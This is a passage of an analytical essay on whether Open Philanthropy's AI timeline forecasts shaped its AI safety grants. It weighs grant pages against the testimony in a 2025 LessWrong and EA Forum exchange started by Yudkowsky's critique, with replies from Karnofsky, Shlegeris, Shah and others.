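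He illustrated the effect of possible harm with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20. A better timeline would not help a funder decide whether to make a grant if they cannot tell whether its expected benefit or its expected harm is larger. If the grant matters only when transformative AI arrives within twenty years, raising the chance of that from 10% to 30% triples both.

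Muehlhauser also gave a reason for the focus that depends little on dates. The AI programme was part of Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, which gives great weight to its grants' effects on the very distant future. For a longtermist, a catastrophe that permanently damages civilisation is about as bad in 2090 as in 2035.

Muehlhauser's opening example was the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. Two American foundations paid for a study of the danger in 1991, its authors briefed two senators, and Congress passed a law later that year. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. He used the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve. It is also an example of philanthropy that needs little forecasting, because the foundations helped by having experts ready when the crisis came.

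In a note, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Two date from 2019 and seventeen from 2020. He explained that yearly spending in the area depended on how much time the staff had and especially on which opportunities came up, so the increase need not be connected with Cotra's work on timelines, which she was doing at the same time.

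### The search for the later forecasts

Open Philanthropy did not mention Cotra's draft or Karnofsky's 2021 figures on any of the fifteen pages. This omission is less significant than it sounds, because most of the grants came before the draft. Only three pages, for the fellowship, CHAI and Redwood Research, cover 2021 grants, and the fellowship award, in April, came before Karnofsky's figures. Cotra had warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect an institutional view, so her draft would have been awkward to cite as the organisation's reason for a grant.

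The pages were also short. Open Philanthropy recommended $9,420,000 for Redwood, a new AI alignment research group, and described the grants in three sentences.

Open Philanthropy staff did cite the later forecasts in a call for applications. *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which had a January 2022 deadline, offered up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. In it, Beckstead and his colleague Asya Bergal wrote that AI might plausibly do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than humans "later this century", which could mean 2030 or 2095. They cited Cotra's draft, two reports by Davidson and *Most Important Century* in a note, but repeated none of the probabilities. They added that their section might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole.

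Beckstead had also investigated the CHAI renewal and the Redwood grants. By late 2021 he knew of the forecasts and was willing to cite them in public, yet the pages for his own grants don't mention them. This may be because the pages had a different audience. He and Bergal thought that researchers would do more useful work if they understood the funder's views about AI, but a grant page is a brief public record and doesn't have that purpose. In April 2022, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* also left out the forecasts. It announced $16.6 million for projects under the call, listed the recipients, and linked to the call for other details.

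### How much silence can show

In September 2016, a month after the first CHAI grant, Open Philanthropy announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that the organisation's reasons had become too complicated to share efficiently. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk, and they still gave only a broad outline. Twelve of the fifteen pages, all but the three earliest, carry a notice that the investigators, or in MIRI's case the committee, reviewed the page but did not write it.

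Karnofsky also named AI as a subject on which careless publicity could hurt the organisation. People might see its staff as alarmists who opposed technology, or as overconfident and obsessed with it. Publishing a year by which AI may transform the world could easily give both impressions, so the writers had a reason to leave it out even when it had mattered. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* also gives a grantee's discomfort as one possible reason for writing little. Recipients' staff reviewed most of these pages before publication, so they could have objected to what was written.

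Short pages remained normal for very large grants. *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, a forum post, covers the largest grant in each of 30 areas as of February 2024. It reports that the main text was a single paragraph for 23 of them, which averaged about $14 million.

The fellowship pages show how much such summaries can omit. Daniel Dewey investigated all four classes of fellows, one of them with a colleague. In 2017 he had argued that machine learning doctoral students were well placed to help if timelines were short. He very probably had the twenty-year horizon in mind when he chose to fund students, but readers of the pages would learn only that AI may change civilisation "eventually".

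Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) also gave no timeline. AI Impacts studies timelines, among other things, but in a two-sentence description the staff mentioned only "strategic questions" about AI risk. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase for the 2018 renewal. Its pages for the 2019 grant to Ought and the 2018 awards to the Future of Humanity Institute are almost as brief. Open Philanthropy did explain that the 2018 scholarships were meant to help the field of technical AI safety grow.

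Staff also changed pages after publishing them. Good Ventures' copy of the Redwood page describes two grants totalling $8,790,000 for work to "improve the long-run future", while Open Philanthropy's own page describes four grants and work to reduce global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists five fellows and $1.3 million, but Open Philanthropy's page lists four and $1 million. None of these changes concerns timelines, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a summary's exact wording.

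A missing timeline is therefore much stronger evidence that timelines didn't affect a grant when the writeup is long than when it is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks it 50% likely that timelines affected the choice of a particular grant. If they did, the staff would say so 60% of the time in a detailed writeup and 5% of the time in a short summary. If they did not, the staff would never mention them. Finding no timeline should lower the reader's estimate to about 29% for the detailed writeup, but only to 49% for the summary. In the table, only the grants to CHAI in 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and CSET in 2019 have detailed writeups, and in all three the staff based most of their argument on the people they were funding and the gap those people would fill.

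## Whether the published numbers directed the money

Open Philanthropy could have published one forecast, believed another and made its grants based on a third. A published timeline is an estimate that the organisation or one of its staff made public, such as Cotra's median of 2050. A private timeline is the forecast that someone who decides on grants believes, and an operative timeline is the arrival date a funder plans for when choosing a grant.

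For example, a funder's best-known report might give a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, while one of its programme officers privately expects it in about 2040 and funds a project that will be useful only if transformative AI arrives by 2030. Her choice is consistent with both forecasts if she thinks the money would do far more good in the early scenario than in the later ones.

Private timelines mattered a good deal at Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it said it had designed its process to put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. Outsiders may therefore learn little from one analyst's report about what the person approving a grant believed.

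### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers of the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum to correct a criticism he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely, had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance that it would ruin humanity. He also believed that these views "were in control of funding" and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

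His example of a bad timeline was Cotra's draft, which had a median thirty years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with it mostly expected AI even later. His example of a bad risk estimate was Carlsmith's 5%, which he blamed on the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of splitting an event into steps and giving each step too low a probability. Six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%, so modest errors at every step compound into a large one.

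Yudkowsky's most direct evidence was his memory of a conversation. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the Cotra and Carlsmith reports represented the organisation's view, and that this sort of worldview would determine MIRI's chances of funding. By his account, applicants should therefore address those premises. If the staff said this, it is evidence that the reports alone don't provide about which timelines Open Philanthropy used in its decisions. But Yudkowsky gave no names, date or exact words, and MIRI, his own institute, had been seeking the money. Carlsmith finished his draft in April 2021, so the conversation probably took place around then or later. If so, it tells us little about the grants of 2016 to 2019.

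Yudkowsky said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had been allowed to direct substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff would not count.

The evidence also had to predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a reply on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said that ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on whatever opinions brought it the most approval, on balance, from people it cared about. The cutoff is reasonable even without that suspicion, because people easily misremember having expected what later happened.

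His test has a weakness, though, because it mostly concerns whether the people who controlled funding held dissenting views, while the charge is about what determined the funding. A grantmaker whose median estimate was 2055 but who spent the whole budget preparing for AI by 2030 would not clearly pass it.

Some replies disputed that the timelines had been bad. On the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, the commenter titotal objected that nobody could know yet, since neither AGI nor ruin had happened. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast AI capable of making the economy grow ten times faster, and his own median for that was still about 2045. These replies are relevant to how much to blame Open Philanthropy, but not to whether the forecasts directed its money, since a bad forecast can do that too.

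### Why he discounts the admitted 10%

Karnofsky's 2016 post gave early arrival a probability of at least 10% and made AI a priority partly for that reason, but Yudkowsky had already ruled out such statements as counterexamples. He described a steamship that has hit an iceberg. One person is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few begin to listen. Then someone in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as the next week. The expert means this as a warning, but the passengers take it to mean that there is no hurry.

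This argument is about persuasion and depends on what the passengers would have done without the expert. Yudkowsky accepted that in a later reply. He was unsure whether even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously if Open Philanthropy had not existed, and he thought its influence became strongly negative after ChatGPT. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, answered that the comparison was unfair unless the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

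The argument is much weaker as an account of the grants, because a 10% estimate can reassure the public and still direct money towards preparing for early arrival. Cotra's draft put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 18%. A funder who accepted that figure should focus mainly on early arrival whenever a grant would do more than about 4.6 times as much good in that scenario as otherwise (0.82 divided by 0.18). The funding could therefore have followed her report completely even if most of the money went to work meant for the 2020s and early 2030s. This calculation does not use her median, the number Yudkowsky objected to most.

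### Which scenarios the money was for

Shlegeris replied most directly to the charge about funding, in the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. His sense was that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with more than a 10% risk of ruin and timelines under thirty years. He said many of the staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He thought their grants would have been very different if they had chosen them on the assumption that AI was more than thirty years away and unlikely to be disastrous.

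He wasn't sure how to make the claim about "most" of the funding precise, and he offered no count. He leads an organisation that received over $9 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave him reason to know what the staff were thinking and to think well of them. He cited only Karnofsky's 2016 post, and he read slightly too much into it. Karnofsky wrote that the 10% estimate affected how high AI ranked among causes, but he didn't write that individual grants should be designed for AI's early arrival.

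Dewey's 2017 talk, which gave a twenty-year criterion for the AI work, would have been better evidence. Dewey recommended grants, and the criterion was a timeline he used in that work, stated publicly five years before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky could still correctly reply that it does not show that Dewey's median timeline was short. But it is hard to maintain that an expectation of AI in thirty years or more was "in control of funding" when Dewey was asking whether grants would help within twenty.

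Karnofsky also replied, saying the best public account of what he had believed for several years was his November 2021 post on the biological anchors. In it he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He could sympathise with an estimate of 40 or 50%, but not with one below 10% or above 50%. In 2025 he wrote that "a 10-50% chance" by 2036 had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action, and like a bold bet compared with what most people seemed to think. This suggests that his private view in those years was a wide range, with "at least 10%" as its lower end.

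He also recalled that, while overseeing the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He wanted to be sure it was taking the best opportunities in each case.

By 2025 Karnofsky's own estimate had risen to a more than 50% chance by about 2031, and he conceded that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he did not accept that bad predictions meant bad decisions. A financial trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge against unwanted risks without working out a full probability distribution for its future price. Karnofsky had wanted to spend only as much effort on forecasting as good decisions required. He also thought that doing more of what people with short timelines wanted would often have been worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research and less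 effort on policy, and some had treated the amount of money given away as a score to maximise.

Karnofsky knows his own beliefs best, though he has an interest in defending his record. The 2021 post supports his description of those beliefs. His account of planning for ten, five and three years relies almost entirely on memory. He named no grant that resulted from this planning, so readers cannot tell whether it changed any decision.

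Another commenter, almost certainly Rohin Shah, largely agreed with Yudkowsky about what Open Philanthropy had believed. Shah had worked at CHAI while Open Philanthropy was funding it. He wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation in about 2020, they would be a median timeline of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin, and said he had some knowledge of this beyond what was public. But he did not think these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always choose to work on early and dangerous scenarios, which are easier to influence.

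Shah's argument fits technical research better than public communication. A funder who expects AI in 2050 can pay a student to study a problem that would matter in 2030, since doing the research doesn't require claiming any date. The same funder would be less willing to pay for a campaign telling the public that AI is ten years away, because by the funder's own estimate the message is probably false. Shah did not know whether Open Philanthropy had turned such projects down, and didn't recall many being ready for funding in 2020. If long median estimates did direct any of the money, public communication seems the most likely area.

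### What the staff and their advisers believed

Shlegeris said that many staff had medians under thirty years. This can be consistent with Shah's figure for the organisation, because if thirty years was roughly the middle of the staff's views, about half of them expected AI sooner. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, wrote on the EA Forum that people around Open Philanthropy had generally seemed to him to have shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

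All three were giving impressions, but those impressions have some support from before ChatGPT, in the complaints Cotra mentioned in 2022 and the short medians Karnofsky mentioned in 2021. Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky said how many of these people made grant decisions. But Yudkowsky was right about at least one leader, since Karnofsky's own published median was 2060, about ten years later than Cotra's.

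Davidson, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, was working on a model with earlier dates before ChatGPT existed. His report on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it, came out about two months after ChatGPT. Shah described its timelines as significantly shorter than Cotra's. Shah thought two months was far too little time for a large, dysfunctional organisation to notice that short timelines had become respectable, alter its strategy, and finish and release a suppressed report, which is a reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy had deliberately held it back.

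A commenter who had been heavily involved in the engineering added that the basic model and argument had been in Davidson's spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking how robust the results were, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. This is a participant's recollection, but it is specific, and anyone with an old copy of the spreadsheet could check it. It is good evidence that ChatGPT did not prompt the work. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because the commenter did not say what dates the spreadsheet gave in 2021, and it is no evidence that Davidson had any power over grants.

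Other people may have kept short timelines to themselves. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or considered senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

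The commenter would not identify the speakers or give details, so nobody else can check the story. If it is accurate, it gives some support to both sides. People with short timelines could reach the funder's staff privately, consistent with Shlegeris's account, but the public didn't hear their views, which is part of Yudkowsky's complaint. Published timelines from those years would then be a poor guide to private ones.

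Another commenter wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they couldn't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If an adviser had posted the hash of a dated forecast in 2018, readers could not have worked out the forecast from it. But the adviser could have released the text in 2025, and anybody could have recomputed the hash to check that the text had not changed.

### The 2017 exercise in Oxford

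Toby Ord had a better record than most of the people in the exchange. In 2017 he asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each date. They did not see one another's curves, and Bostrom did not take part. Ord looked at the curves again before replying to Yudkowsky, and reported eight medians:

2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

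The middle of the list is 2034, seventeen years away at the time. Six of the eight people expected AGI within eighteen years, and only two gave a median more than thirty years away. This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, at least for this group. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as an example of Oxford effective altruism, said his own timelines had been wrong then, but that people should not treat him as representative of the others.

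The exercise is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy. The institute's staff received Open Philanthropy's money but did not approve its grants. They could still influence its thinking, and it admired Bostrom's work, so Ord's list is evidence about people whose advice it might have taken. MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff also had timelines of ten to twenty years, but Open Philanthropy could have listened to such people without adopting their dates.

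An exercise held in 2015 or 2019 might also have produced later dates. MacAskill remembered 2017 as the time of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for five-year timelines and the success of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had frightened people.

MacAskill also remembered Ord's median as fifteen years, or 2032, while Ord's own curve gave 2034. The difference is trivial, but most of the other claims in the exchange come from equally old memories, and nobody produced a document to correct them.

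### Publicity and pressure on grantees

Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had been guided by Cotra's estimate and had promoted it. His complaint about the promotion is partly separate from his complaint about money. He said he would probably not have objected if the organisation had labelled the estimate obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on.

Open Philanthropy did less to promote the estimate than this suggests. Cotra had circulated it only as a draft, with a disclaimer. Shah recalled nothing he would call primarily an effort to promote the beliefs, and thought the staff published their reports to improve the discussion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another effective altruist who replied on the EA Forum, saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. He thought Yudkowsky overstated the beliefs but had the direction of the disagreement right.

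A large funder can influence others' views even when it publishes a disclaimer. Shah acknowledged that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, though he attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. The influence did not always favour late dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, confirmed in the LessWrong thread that he regarded his later work as building on Cotra's, though another participant thought he was giving her too much credit.

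Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers knew "where their bread is buttered" and told the funder what it wanted to hear. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy's staff trying to prevent this. While he was at CHAI, he asked a staff member for their view on a question, and they refused to answer because they did not want grantees adjusting their work to fit it. He found the refusal frustrating and argued with them.

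Shah's memory is hard to reconcile with that of Yudkowsky, who recalls staff telling him which premises to address. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two men may have spoken to different people in different years. But if Open Philanthropy had a general policy of telling applicants which timeline to assume, it did not apply that policy to one of its main academic grantees.

The only numerical test of the suspicion went against Yudkowsky. His example was a funder that hires superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and is told that AI has a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter checked the report of the forecasting tournament he seemed to have in mind and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. Another commenter pointed out that in 2022 the superforecasters had expected the largest training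 run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that of 2030 to cost $100 million, whereas Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy should have underestimated by much less.

Yudkowsky suggested that the organisation might secretly have wanted disagreement only if it favoured later dates and lower risk. He said that a contest it ran for challenges to its views had awarded all the money to entries of that kind. The other commenter replied that one could just as easily argue that a funder would want superforecasters to sound more extreme so that it looked moderate. An explanation that fits errors in either direction doesn't explain much. Open Philanthropy took over the contest after its original backer, the cryptocurrency company FTX, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared. By Yudkowsky's own rule about dates, the awards probably shouldn't count.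 Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that he should update somewhat towards the superforecasters having been honest and badly wrong.

### Checking the claims against the grant pages

Almost all the testimony comes from memory, up to nine years after the events. The grant pages were written at the time, but only some of the testimony can be checked against them.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What the grant pages add |
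|---|---|---|
| Long medians controlled the funding | Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him, and the published reports | Evidence against it for MIRI in 2016 and OpenAI in 2017; no test for later grants |
| Most AI safety money was for scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk | Shlegeris's impression and the 2016 post | Support on timelines from two grants, but none for "most" |
| Staff planned for ten, five and three years | Karnofsky's memory | Slight support from one phrase on the OpenAI page |
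| Many staff had medians under thirty years | Impressions of Shlegeris and MacAskill | Nothing |
| Davidson's takeoff model existed by December 2021 | Memory of someone who helped build it | Nothing |
| Some advisers hid short timelines in 2018 | One commenter's memory of a private talk | Nothing |

The two pages that mention a twenty-year horizon are evidence against the broad form of Yudkowsky's charge. The advisers objected that MIRI's theoretical research would be of little use if AI came soon, the opposite of what one would expect from a funder planning around a distant date. In OpenAI's case, early arrival was a reason to give more. But the OpenAI page also supports part of what Yudkowsky said about beliefs, because "sooner than expected" suggests that the staff privately expected AI later than the date they were planning for.

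The grant pages can't settle the narrower charge that the Cotra and Carlsmith reports decided MIRI's chances of funding. Open Philanthropy made its 2016, 2017 and 2019 grants to MIRI before either report existed. If it later refused MIRI money because of the reports, no page would record the refusal, because it published pages only for grants. Internal notes on rejected applications would be the best evidence, but nobody in the exchange produced any.

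Shlegeris's claim about most of the money is equally hard to confirm, because most of the money described on the seventeen pages went to grants with no stated timeline. He may well be right about those grants too, but much of the money paid for training researchers and building institutions, which would be useful on either timeline.

One participant also repeated a rumour that Open Philanthropy had wanted people to think it did not take MIRI seriously, after academics dismissed the institute as cranks. Staff did write on the 2016 page that the size of the grant was partly a signal, but they described it as a signal of qualified support. Nothing on the page confirms or rules out the story about the academics.

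Even a search of the grant record for a particular person can miss funding for that person's work. A commenter searched Open Philanthropy's past AI grants for Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting project, found nothing that seemed to fit, and guessed that someone else had paid for it. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the project. He thought the commenter had missed the funding because the money went directly to Hypermind, the company that ran the forecasts.
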